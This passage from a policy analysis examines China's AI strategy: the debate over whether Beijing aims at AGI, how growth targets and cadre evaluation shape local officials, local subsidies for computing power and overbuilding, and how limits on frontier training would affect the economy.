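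Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, disagrees. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the Party has made a central aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In his view, frontier research and diffusion support each other. Diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs give China control of a technology it would otherwise have to get from abroad.

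Johnson builds the case from a series of documents:

- The 2017 plan included theories of general AI among its research tasks.
- In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that scientists should venture into the uncharted parts of AI.
- In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI".
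- Anhui wrote a three-year plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025, and Inner Mongolia held a competition for applying it.
- In April 2025 Shanghai named several branches of AGI research, the same month that Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI.
- In June 2025 MIIT told industry officials to plan general and industry-specific large models together.

Johnson sees AI Plus as the culmination of this series, and argues that the State Council made "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernising the country by promoting agents and basic models.

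That last step is the weakest. The AI Plus opinions do not contain the term "artificial general intelligence", and the adoption target covers smartwatches and cars as well as agents, so China could get a long way towards it by selling devices. The evidence from the MIIT meeting has a similar problem. The phrase Johnson quotes from it, 通用大模型, means general-purpose large models, which include ordinary chatbots, so the ministry could want such models in factories without wanting human-level AI.

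Some of the local evidence is also weak. Anhui's competition offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province, and Inner Mongolia paired its competition with a centre for combining AI with industry. Both look a lot like a renamed version of the local economic promotion that followed the 2017 plan.

The Beijing measures are better evidence of real ambition, but they describe robots and brain-inspired systems as routes to AGI. A limit on very large training runs might leave much of that research unaffected.

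Later documents give Johnson more support. The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring how to develop AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Chongqing's AI plan includes a dedicated AGI programme led by the city's general AI institute. In October 2026, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, hosted a People's Daily programme about AI Plus, which fits Johnson's claim that the two efforts belong together.

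Yet none of the 13 indicators that Chongqing's officials chose to track measures progress towards AGI. Eleven of them, including the adoption rate, are indicative, not binding. The two binding indicators limit illegal information in training data and set a minimum pass rate for what models generate. If officials had to choose, the plan's wording would put content control ahead of both adoption and AGI.

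*我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's computing capacity for AI grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, and that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips came into use. A cluster of that size suits frontier training, but its owner could also use it to run models for millions of customers.

Johnson is probably right that the leadership wants both general AI and wide adoption. That makes restraint harder for leaders than the application-first account suggests, because they would be giving up an ambition of their own. But it does not show that adoption depends on frontier training. Frontier training may depend on adoption more than the reverse, because firms that use AI pay for it, report its faults and ask for something better, which gives laboratories money and a reason to train the next model. Wang Ruomeng described this as letting application pull innovation along.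 If it works, each year of AI Plus will create more customers who want frontier models to keep improving, and restraint will become harder even though the adoption targets never required better models.

Better evidence would come from choices where adoption and frontier training compete, such as whether officials send scarce chips to laboratories training new models or to firms running existing ones. Public spending would also help if budgets separated the two. The national system for monitoring AI could settle part of the question once it exists, since officials who count only users and factories will have less reason to defend frontier training than officials who must also report how their best models compare with American ones. If adoption kept rising through a long gap between major Chinese model releases, that would be good evidence that adoption doesn't depend on them.

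### The risks of spreading AI quickly

Some of the danger in AI Plus doesn't depend on new models. In its explanation of the May rules, the CAC warned that agents, because they act on their own and have broad permissions, could leak private data, take actions nobody authorised or behave in ways their operators can't control. It also noted that people were already using them on a large scale. Connecting more systems to AI also creates more places to attack, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told Economic Daily that agents can now find software flaws cheaply and in bulk.

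A halt to frontier training would do nothing about this, and it might make things worse if officials treated existing models as safe because training of new ones had stopped.

Speed also makes it harder to change course. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the May rules as the first time Chinese regulators have systematically treated agents as future digital infrastructure. Infrastructure is difficult to switch off. In China's most advanced smart factories, according to Li, AI is already involved in more than 70 per cent of business activities. If engineers found a dangerous fault in a model that thousands of such factories relied on, regulators would have to choose between leaving it running and stopping production. None of the four steps of restraint would prevent this dilemma, because they all apply to new models.

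Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, while education, healthcare and public governance should not rush. Chongqing wants an emergency "circuit breaker" and the ability to control AI systems with one click, but it doesn't explain how a hospital or power company would keep operating after someone used it.

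A recall also depends on knowing where agents are running and who is responsible for them. MIIT's manufacturing plan calls for officials to "explore" ways to register agents, verify their identity and manage their access. The plan sets a 2027 deadline for the 1,000 industrial agents but no date for this work.

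## Growth targets and officials' careers

China could meet most of its numerical AI targets with today's models. But it also has a target for economic growth, and an official who relies on AI projects to reach it could resist a safety limit without caring much about AI itself. The strength of that resistance would depend on how much growth affects an official's career and how much of the growth comes from training new models.

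### From the national target to the mayor

Every March the State Council announces the year's growth target at the national legislature's meeting. The target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 per cent, slightly lower than the target of about 5 per cent in each of the previous three years. Provincial, city, county and township governments each set their own target after negotiating with the level above.

Growth targets tend to rise as they pass from the national government to lower levels. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, give the example of a national target of 6 per cent. A province might respond with 7 per cent, which puts pressure on its cities to aim for at least 7, and a city might then choose 8 and press its counties for more. From 2004 to 2022 the average provincial target was higher than the national one, and the average city target was higher still. Before 2010 each step down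 added about two percentage points, though the gaps have since narrowed.

Provinces set growth targets higher than Beijing expects without being ordered to. A governor who promises 7 per cent when Beijing expects 6 can miss the promise and still satisfy Beijing, and can also use the high target to push the mayors below to do more.

Superiors check progress during the year. A mayor whose city is behind on its growth target by the summer can start building a road, a subway line or an industrial district. Local governments keep such projects in reserve, and statistical rules let them count part of a project's value towards GDP before it is finished.

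### How the Party marks its officials

The Party assesses its officials, or "cadres", at the end of the year through a system called cadre evaluation. Each level of government assesses the leaders one level down, so a province assesses its mayors and a city its county leaders.

Edin, in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003), describes how this worked in prosperous coastal counties in the late 1990s. Township leaders signed contracts with the county, which ranked their targets by importance:

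- Soft targets carried the least weight.
- Hard targets were mostly economic and affected bonuses and political rewards. One township in Shandong had to reach an industrial output of 700 million yuan and a profit of 54 million.
- Veto targets were mostly political, and missing one cancelled out everything else a leader had achieved that year. Family planning and social order were veto targets everywhere. In one county in Zhejiang, a demonstration of more than 50 people was enough to fail.

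Scholars usually class growth as a hard target. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) goes further, calling it a veto target in many cases. But a 2017 scorecard for township leaders in Laiwu, a district in Shandong, reproduced in Su and Tao's *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), doesn't fit that description. Out of 1,000 points, construction projects and attracting investment were worth 100 each, government revenue 80, and Party-building 230. All the veto items were social, including workplace safety, pollution, food safety and deaths in fires.

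The points don't determine the result either. Under Party guidelines from 2009, an official's colleagues and immediate subordinates read a fact sheet on the official's achievements, then grade the official from A to D on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. The Party handles promotion through a separate procedure with its own rules.

The evaluation of officials has also changed under Xi. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer describes how the system works. Local officials who spoke to The Diplomat treated growth as a lower priority than inspections and paperwork. One gave the example of a township that helps farmers raise pigs. Inspectors used to check whether each family had its pigs, but now they also want the bidding documents and photographs of the handover.

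Officials who work this way would probably accept a rule on testing models before release, because much of it would involve paperwork. But they might fail to notice that a model was dangerous if the laboratory's documents were perfect.

The leadership can also use cadre evaluation to enforce limits. It has added carbon targets to these evaluations, according to China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, and Dong Xiucheng, a professor in Beijing, sees this as a shift from soft guidance to hard constraints. Beijing could similarly give local leaders a career reason to enforce restraint on AI, for example by making an unlicensed training run a veto item alongside workplace accidents.

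Local officials would also have a reason to hide violations. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang found in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that mayors who reported success in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted. A measure of enforcement that mayors couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion.

### What officials do when growth falls short

Chang and colleagues measured how local governments respond to pressure from growth targets. They calculated a "GDP gap", the actual growth rate minus the target, for each province and city. Their model controlled for actual growth, so it in effect compared places with similar growth whose leaders had set different targets. It also controlled for lasting differences between places and for nationwide events in a given year.

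For each percentage point by which growth fell short of the target:

- provinces raised infrastructure investment by about 0.4 per cent of GDP
- cities increased land sales by about 0.07 per cent of GDP
- city debt rose by 0.76 per cent of GDP, most of it through financing companies that local governments set up to borrow for them.

Provinces that hit their growth target exactly had increased infrastructure investment by about 1.25 per cent of GDP more than those that narrowly missed or beat it. This suggests that some of them used infrastructure spending to reach the target.

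Local governments also raised targets quickly after a good year but cut them slowly after a bad one, so targets stayed too high as the economy slowed after 2010. From 2011 to 2019 the average city target exceeded national growth every year, and the gaps added up to 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying 18.4 by 0.76 gives an estimate that over-optimistic targets added 14.0 per cent of GDP to local government debt.

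The estimate is rough. The economists derived the figure of 0.76 from debt data for 2015 to 2022, which include the pandemic, and applied it to a period that starts four years earlier. When they calculated the gap from the previous year's growth instead, the debt result fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out target-driven borrowing by cities that met their targets.

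Even so, local governments had chosen these targets themselves and still borrowed heavily to reach them. Officials can evidently feel bound by a target they have no legal obligation to meet.

Growth targets don't depend on frontier models in particular, since a mayor who lost some growth to a limit on AI could try to make it up by building a road or a subway line. But the mayor would have to pay for the construction, and local governments have less room to borrow than they did a decade ago. Their debt, including that of their financing companies, rose from about 42 per cent of GDP in 2015 to nearly 69 per cent in 2022.

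### Does growth earn promotion?

A common explanation for this borrowing is that officials compete for promotion, and those with the fastest growth win. An influential study, *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), supports this explanation. It found that better economic performance made China's top provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to be removed between 1979 and 1995.

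Much of the later work contradicts this. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, looked at members of the Party's Central Committee and found no evidence that strong growth earned a higher rank at any Party congress of the reform era. Education, ties to top leaders and success in collecting revenue all helped. Su and Tao followed provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 and also found that growth didn't improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did.

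Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2013), in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. Leaders whose provinces' economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted, and the link was stronger for those who had worked with top politicians.

The case looks weaker still for city leaders. Landry found in *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China* that a city's economic performance had little effect on whether its mayor was promoted or removed between 1990 and 2000. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) found no correlation between growth and promotion among city leaders, and re-ran the main studies that had reported one. Those studies' results either came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the method. Wiebe found a correlation among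 county leaders, however, so competition for promotion based on growth may be real at lower levels.

Connections have since become more important at the top. SCCEI's *Experience vs. Connections*, a Stanford summary of research by Ruixue Jia and Yiqing Xu, covers about 1,600 Central Committee members. At the 2017 Party congress, ties to Xi improved an official's chances of reaching the highest bodies much more than ties to the Party leader had before.

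Growth probably does less for a career than Li and Zhou's result suggests, at least for the provincial and city leaders who oversee China's main AI centres. Officials still borrow heavily to reach their targets, possibly because some believe that growth brings promotion even if the statistics don't support it. Another possible reason is that local governments need growth to pay their bills, because a 1994 tax reform moved revenue to the central government but left them with the same responsibilities. Wiebe mentions this as an alternative explanation, and it fits the finding by Shih and colleagues that collecting revenue helped careers.

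If promotion depends mainly on ties to Xi, the Party secretary of Beijing or Shanghai would gain little by defending a local AI lab against a limit that Xi openly supported. But officials who want revenue would still have a reason to ask for exemptions and delays if their city depends on AI firms for taxes.

### What the five-year plan asks for

The 15th Five-Year Plan has three headline indicators that bear on this question, all of them indicative. EUCLERA's translation gives them as follows.

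| Indicator | Starting point | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% in 2025 | Within a "reasonable range", with a target set each year |
| Growth in research and development spending | 9.1% in 2025 | Over 7% a year |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% in 2024 | 12.5% in 2030 |

A "reasonable range" leaves room for a bad year, but the plan also repeats the goal of doubling GDP per person between 2020 and 2035. The economy grew by 8.1, 3, 5.2, 5 and 5 per cent from 2021 to 2025, so meeting that goal requires average growth of about 4.5 per cent a year for another decade, or slightly less because the population is shrinking. The bottom of the 2026 target range is close to that average.

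China should still be able to meet its research spending target under most forms of restraint. The target measures money spent, so a laboratory that moved its engineers from training models to safety research would contribute just as much. China also spends nearly 4 trillion yuan a year on research across all fields, including vaccines and aircraft, and the target allows spending to grow more slowly than it did in 2025.

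The digital target looks more demanding. The 10.5 per cent share is a 2024 figure, so the rise to 12.5 per cent is spread over six years. These industries would have to grow about 2.9 per cent a year faster than the economy, or roughly 7.6 per cent a year if GDP grew 4.5 per cent. If the rise took five years, those figures would be about 3.5 and 8.2 per cent.

Frontier training is likely to be a very small part of this. China's statistics bureau counts four groups of businesses as core digital industries:

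- makers of digital products such as phones, computers and chips
- firms that sell, rent and repair those products
- telecoms, software and internet services
- businesses built on data, such as online platforms and digital media.

Together they produce nearly 15 trillion yuan of China's GDP of about 140 trillion. Models and software frameworks brought in roughly 84 billion yuan in 2025, equal to about 0.6 per cent of that 15 trillion. This comparison overstates the segment's share, because the 84 billion is revenue, while GDP counts only the value that a firm adds to what it buys in. Training the most capable models is only one part of the segment.

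The AI model segment is growing quickly, so its share of the core digital industries could rise. If GDP grows 4.5 per cent a year, these industries must add about 7 trillion yuan of output to reach the 2030 target. If revenue from models would otherwise increase tenfold by then, and a halt to frontier training prevented all of that increase, the loss would be about 750 billion yuan, or roughly a tenth of the output that must be added. That would make the target harder to reach, but phones, chips, telecoms and ordinary software would still matter far more to meeting it.

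### Why a weak economy makes AI more valuable

AI matters more to the leadership than these sums suggest, because older sources of growth are weakening. The plan acknowledges that "effective demand is sluggish" and lists property, local government debt and smaller financial institutions among the unresolved risks.

Property and infrastructure construction have made up more than 30 per cent of GDP in recent years, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite. Local governments' income from land sales peaked at over 8 trillion yuan in 2020. When families stop buying flats, developers stop buying land, and a mayor loses both growth and the income that might have funded other sources of growth. Consumer spending can't easily make up the loss. Household debt rose from 18 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 64 per cent in 2023, and the plan acknowledges considerable pressure on jobs and incomes.

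AI gives officials new projects to build, such as data centres and factory upgrades, which add to GDP during construction and may raise productivity afterwards. AI also suits a government that is better at expanding supply than at getting households to spend. But it could weaken demand further if firms use it to replace workers, who then spend less.

The AI industry is far too small to take property's place soon. Its official revenue of 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1 per cent of GDP. The leadership would mainly be reluctant to give up the prospect of future growth, which for the next few years depends more on spreading AI through the economy than on training better models.

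### The 2026 campaign against growth at any cost

Beijing has reasons to be unhappy with how officials pursue growth. Chang and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2008, provinces with faster GDP growth also had faster growth in company revenue and retail sales, but that these links largely disappeared from 2011 to 2019. Officials still met or nearly met their growth targets, but GDP growth had become a much weaker indicator of whether firms and households were doing well.

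In late February 2026 the Party began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct" view of good performance. Its main targets were debt, fraud and vanity projects. Analysts saw the campaign as a sign that leaders wanted to play down headline growth figures (Chen 2026, *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets*).

Officials weren't sure what the campaign against chasing growth meant for them. *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Tang Dajie, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, who said that Beijing had not explained how it would change its appraisal of growth. Many provincial leaders responded cautiously, repeating central slogans and stepping up their efforts on technological innovation. If officials respond this way, the campaign could end up helping AI projects.

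In June the Party publicised three cases of misconduct. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes how the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. The city charged state-owned companies for land they had received free, then gave the money back as compensation, and it did this as many as 18 times with one plot. A district in Gansu passed off a landscaping project as flood control to get 56 million yuan in treasury bonds. The third case, in Zhejiang, involved hidden debt.

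By 24 August the campaign had "basically concluded", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). Xi called for better "differentiated assessment", which presumably means judging different places or posts by different standards. The announcement listed no indicators and did not mention AI.

An official can earn credit for AI even if the scorecard has no separate indicator for it. A new computing centre could count as both a construction project and investment on a scorecard like Laiwu's. AI adoption could count too, because performance reviews take account of progress on the five-year plan, which includes AI Plus.

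If the Party keeps punishing officials for vanity projects, they may become less keen on data centres that nobody needs. They would not have the same reason to oppose a successful laboratory, which pays taxes, employs graduates and doesn't require the city to hide any debt.

### Which limits would threaten growth

A month or two of testing before release would have no visible effect on annual GDP. Developers would lose some sales if delays were longer or if they could release only to vetted customers. But the whole models segment's revenue equalled 0.06 per cent of GDP in 2025, so even a large fall would hardly show in the national figures. Conditions on large training runs might reduce orders for chips and servers, though most of that demand would remain if regulators licensed most runs.

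A halt to frontier training could do more damage, mainly through hardware. Chips, computing and other AI infrastructure brought in about 456 billion yuan in 2025. If a halt somehow wiped out that entire segment along with the models segment, the loss would be about 0.4 per cent of GDP. That would take growth below the bottom of the 2026 range in a year when the economy would otherwise grow by 4.8 per cent.

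The real loss would almost certainly be much smaller. Firms would still need chips to run existing models, and revenue overstates what these businesses add to GDP. The harm would fall mostly on a few rich cities, whose leaders would have good reason to complain. A halt would be easiest to approve in a year when growth was comfortably on target.

The leadership could also change the growth target. It lowered the national figure in stages from 8 per cent in 2011 to 5 per cent in 2023, and set none in 2020, during the pandemic. A lower target would do less to help local governments that need the revenue, so Beijing might have to compensate the cities that lost most.

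These estimates assume that AI's contribution to growth stays modest until 2030. If China's leaders came to believe that the next generation of models could do much of the work of scientists and engineers, a halt would mean giving up far more growth than any current target requires. They would then have a much stronger economic reason to keep training, possibly just as the models became more dangerous.

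## Local subsidies for computing power

Officials who want growth from AI often start with computing power, because a new data centre counts as investment before it has any customers. Public money supports computing in four main ways. Cities give firms vouchers towards renting computing power, provinces cut data centres' electricity bills, state-owned companies build computing centres, and MIIT, the industry ministry, runs competitions for better equipment. Restraint would affect the recipients very differently.

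### Vouchers

A compute voucher (算力券) pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. Vouchers are typically worth about $140,000 to $200,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, though Zhejiang has offered up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Local governments fund the vouchers, and the NDRC, China's planning commission, encourages them to do so. After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC added vouchers to its guidance for "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national project to build large computing clusters in western China, where energy is abundant.

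The conditions vary from place to place:

- Beijing's new voucher, which Beijing Youth Daily (2026) described in September, is for small technology firms and start-up teams. It covers up to 25 per cent of a contract, with a yearly limit of 500,000 yuan for firms in recognised incubators and 200,000 for others. Experts review every project, and the voucher expires within a year.
- Nantong, in Jiangsu, pays half. One local firm rented computing for a year at a price of 504,000 yuan and paid 252,000, Economic Daily (2026) reported.
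- Hubei promised in September to raise its subsidy rate and to cover AI models and tokens (the units of text by which AI services bill their customers). National Business Daily (2026) found the promise in a package of measures to support the province's economy in the second half of the year.
- Shanghai wants its subsidies to help private firms rent computing for training large models as well as for using them, according to Yicai (2026).

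Many local governments also issue "model vouchers", which help firms buy access to an existing model. Firms can spend these only on models registered with the CAC, the internet regulator, so the subsidy already depends on its approval. A city could add a safety test to that condition without changing the rest of the scheme.

### How much training a voucher pays for

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Zhejiang, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), which it priced at $2 each. At that price, Zhejiang's 8 million yuan buys about 550,000 chip-hours, a fifth of V3's total, and a typical voucher buys 70,000 to 100,000, or roughly 3 per cent.

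Frontier runs have grown since then. Laboratories rarely publish chip-hours for their newest models, but the size of China's clusters allows a rough estimate. By June 2026 the country had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and one cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips was in use. The table assumes that a laboratory uses all the chips in a cluster for 90 days.

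| Training run | Chip-hours | Share paid by a typical voucher | Share paid by 8 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2.79 million | 2.5–3.6% | 20% |
| 10,000 chips for 90 days | 21.6 million | 0.3–0.5% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216 million | 0.03–0.05% | 0.25% |

The largest of these runs would cost about $430 million at $2 an hour, and Zhejiang's maximum voucher would pay for five and a half hours on the cluster.

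Even these shares are probably too high. DeepSeek's total left out the experiments that came before the final run. Rents also rose in 2026, and many Chinese chips do less work per hour than the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used.

So vouchers do little to pay for frontier training. They help small firms run existing models or train small ones for a particular trade. The Nantong firm's whole contract, at $2 an hour, would cover about four chips running all year. Shanghai's policy is a partial exception because it names large-model training, but its value to a frontier laboratory would depend on how much the city will pay per firm.

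Vouchers are also easy to withdraw. A city that stopped issuing them would upset some small firms, but it would have no remaining obligation once the last ones expired.

### Cheaper electricity

Power subsidies matter more to large developers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). Local governments fund the subsidies and increased them after technology companies complained that chips from Huawei and Cambricon used more electricity than Nvidia's, according to *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (Trivium China, 2025).

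Electricity discounts can be worth far more than any voucher. At an illustrative price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would spend about 350 million yuan on electricity. A 50 per cent discount would save it about 175 million yuan, more than twenty times Zhejiang's maximum voucher.

The subsidies depend on who made the data centre's chips. A data centre can qualify whether its customers are training a frontier model or running a chatbot that answers questions about train times. Provinces could refuse the discount to unlicensed training runs, but a laboratory with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars might pay the full price instead.

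### Computing centres and competitions

Tao writes that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, with large technology firms and state-owned enterprises in the lead. The central government encouraged them to build "moderately ahead" of demand, so some unused capacity was part of the policy from the start.

Small places are also competing for investment in computing. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre designed partly for training new AI models. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan by 2030 on a data and computing park on a barren island. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026), which reports both projects, describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities have lost investment to towns and counties.

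MIIT's competitions support the equipment inside such centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) invited companies and public institutions to compete for subsidies and other help to deliver 22 computing technologies by 2026. The list covers computing, storage, networks, applications, energy use and *anquan* (safety or security). Here *anquan* means keeping computing centres running reliably, with monitoring software and maintenance robots, and does not concern dangerous models. The winners' work would lower the cost of training models, but also of running existing ones.

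### How much computing China has

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025*, 2026) and 2,185 in June 2026. The rise between June and September equals the capacity of about 27 centres the size of Jiashan's first phase.

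Another official body, the National Institute of Data Development, put the June figure at about 2,400, a tenth higher than MIIT's (Internet Info Agency (2026)), so the count isn't exact. Both figures measure the hardware's theoretical capacity, and neither separates training from other uses.

MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. Reaching it from September's level would require growth of about 37 per cent a year, much slower than the current pace. The plan also calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure and more clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips or larger.

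A cap on large training runs would not by itself stop MIIT from meeting its 9,800 target, because the ministry counts installed capacity regardless of how customers use it. But if many of the new clusters were meant for frontier training, a cap would reduce demand for them, and officials would have less reason to build all the capacity the target requires.

### Who has come to depend on the spending

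Local debt is the most obvious source of resistance. Study Times (2026), the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, described in November how local state-owned companies had rushed into computing to get an "entry ticket" to the industry. They bought low- and mid-range chips before finding customers, and the chips couldn't keep up with larger models. If a computing centre fails commercially, its owner can't recover the cost of construction, maintenance, power and chips that lose value every year. The newspaper warned of long-term debt pressure and even financial risk. Heavily indebted Guizhou hosts some of China's biggest data centres, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*.

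These centres have never had frontier customers, so a cap on large training runs wouldn't take any from them. It could still hurt them indirectly if chips freed from frontier training went to hospitals and factories, which would then have less reason to use a weak local centre. Fast-growing demand could offset some of that loss. A Tencent cloud executive said in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, though Tencent sells computing and has an interest in that view (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)).

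Electricity producers have a different stake in computing, as sellers of power. China's five-year energy plan, published in June 2026, treats computing as a new source of demand for power and calls for direct connections between data centres and renewable energy. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, observes that the largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms often produce more than the grid can take. A wind farm earns the same whether its power is used to train new models or run old ones, so a training cap would hurt its owner only if the data centre had no other use for its chips.

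If demand for training declined sharply, western data centres' ability to serve coastal customers instead would depend partly on distance. Training can happen far from any customer, but someone talking to a chatbot expects a quick reply. The NDRC (2026) says that new cables have cut the transmission delay from every province to the eight national computing hubs to under 20 milliseconds. That is short enough for most everyday uses, so western centres could probably serve those customers.

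Chinese chipmakers get many of their orders because of government policy. In late 2025 Beijing banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Tao reports that even projects already under construction had to replace their foreign chips. Under a plan still in draft in June 2026, China would spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres using 80 per cent home-grown technology (Constantin 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). If training were capped, chipmakers would probably lose orders for the biggest clusters, but running models also takes many chips.

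The firms with the most to lose are large technology companies, which depend far less on local subsidies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in. ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao, uses about a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all the space it uses. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), the source of these figures, also estimates that state-owned telecoms carriers own a third of national capacity. If ByteDance trained fewer large models, some of its landlords could lose rent, and state-owned ones could complain to the government through their own channels.

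A cap on large training runs and a fall in the use of AI would therefore hurt different groups.

| Group | Cap on large training runs | Fall in AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories and their parent companies | Large loss | Large loss |
| Owners of the biggest clusters | Some loss, until other customers fill the space | Large loss |
| Chinese chipmakers | Fewer orders for the biggest clusters | Large loss |
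| Cities with weak, indebted centres | Possible loss if better chips enter their market | Large loss |
| Power companies and renewable projects | Little loss if the chips stay busy | Loss of demand |
| Small firms with vouchers | Possibly cheaper computing | Loss for those that sell AI services |

The local interests that subsidies have created mostly depend on people using AI. They would resist a broad crackdown on AI much harder than a limit on training that left existing models alone. Beijing would have to persuade them that a training limit wouldn't lead to a broader crackdown, and an indebted city might not want to take that risk.

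Small firms might welcome a cap if it freed up capacity and lowered prices, at least until they wanted a better model. The co-founder of one Beijing start-up told Economic Daily that its development team was spending more than 6,000 yuan per person each month on tokens. The newspaper also found that existing computing platforms catered mainly to developers of general-purpose models and served smaller firms poorly.

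### Are the centres standing empty?

If many centres already sit idle, Beijing might be glad to stop building them. The evidence of idleness is real but messy. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, collected several estimates in July:

- One centre in a western city, with about 1,000 AI chips, had filled less than half its racks. The servers it had installed were in use less than 30 per cent of the time, while running costs exceeded 30 million yuan a year.
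- A research institute at Inspur, a server maker, put average use of AI computing centres nationwide at about 30 per cent.
- Sources who spoke to Reuters estimated 20 to 30 per cent for some data centres.
- A report from the bank JPMorgan cited an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle.

MIIT put overall use of the country's computing facilities much higher, at 71.4 per cent in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

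The estimates measure different things. Guancha explains that people in the industry may measure how many racks are filled, how many machines are switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work advances a model's training, or how much of the computing has paying customers. A centre could have full racks but very few paying customers. The 80 per cent figure also combines ordinary data centres, which store files and host websites, with centres built for AI.

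Everlyn and colleagues, who track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, find high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI, and call it lazy to assume that China's data centres are empty. Study Times also reports that the leading internet companies are running their advanced chips at full load. Frontier training and idle local centres mostly use different machines, so Beijing could close half the empty centres without slowing frontier training. Overcapacity therefore gives the leadership a reason to cut wasteful spending, but little reason to limit training.

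### What Beijing has done about overbuilding

The central government has repeatedly warned local governments. Since August 2025, NDRC officials have told them not to rush blindly into new industries, most recently robots, according to a Beijing Daily commentary (2026). In July 2026, the commission called for computing facilities to be sited in a coordinated way and built in an "orderly" one (NDRC briefing, 2026). By September, Securities Times (2026) was reporting risk controls for the next round of building.

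None of this caps new projects. Beijing wants fewer badly planned centres, but it still wants more computing power. The NDRC's spokesperson said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, and MIIT's 2030 target is almost four times September's capacity.

These warnings are part of a wider campaign against "involution" (内卷). The word began as internet slang for exhausting competition that leaves no one better off, and officials now use it for price wars and duplicated investment. *Punching Down* (Thornton, 2025) traces how it moved into policy. The Politburo denounced "involutionary" competition in July 2024, and that December the Party's annual economic conference blamed local governments as well as companies. In mid-2025 the Party's theory journal criticised places that competed by offering subsidies. That September, Xi promised to punish officials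 for using illegal methods to attract investment.

Thornton doubts that the campaign addresses the real problem, and argues that it shifts blame from the top leadership to local officials and companies while giving the centre more control over the economy. The central government itself feeds some of the competition it condemns. Thornton cites Rhodium Group research which found that the central government paid for 90 per cent of the subsidies for car buyers. These subsidies probably contributed to price wars among carmakers.

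Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, is more pessimistic about whether any such campaign can last. Local officials have wide freedom over economic policy, and their superiors compare them with one another, so they all promote whichever industry Xi Jinping favours. A crackdown can curb excess capacity for a while or push it into a new industry, but the excess returns. Xie notes that provinces now compete to build the biggest AI hub. Shaanxi, better known for coal, plans an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan.

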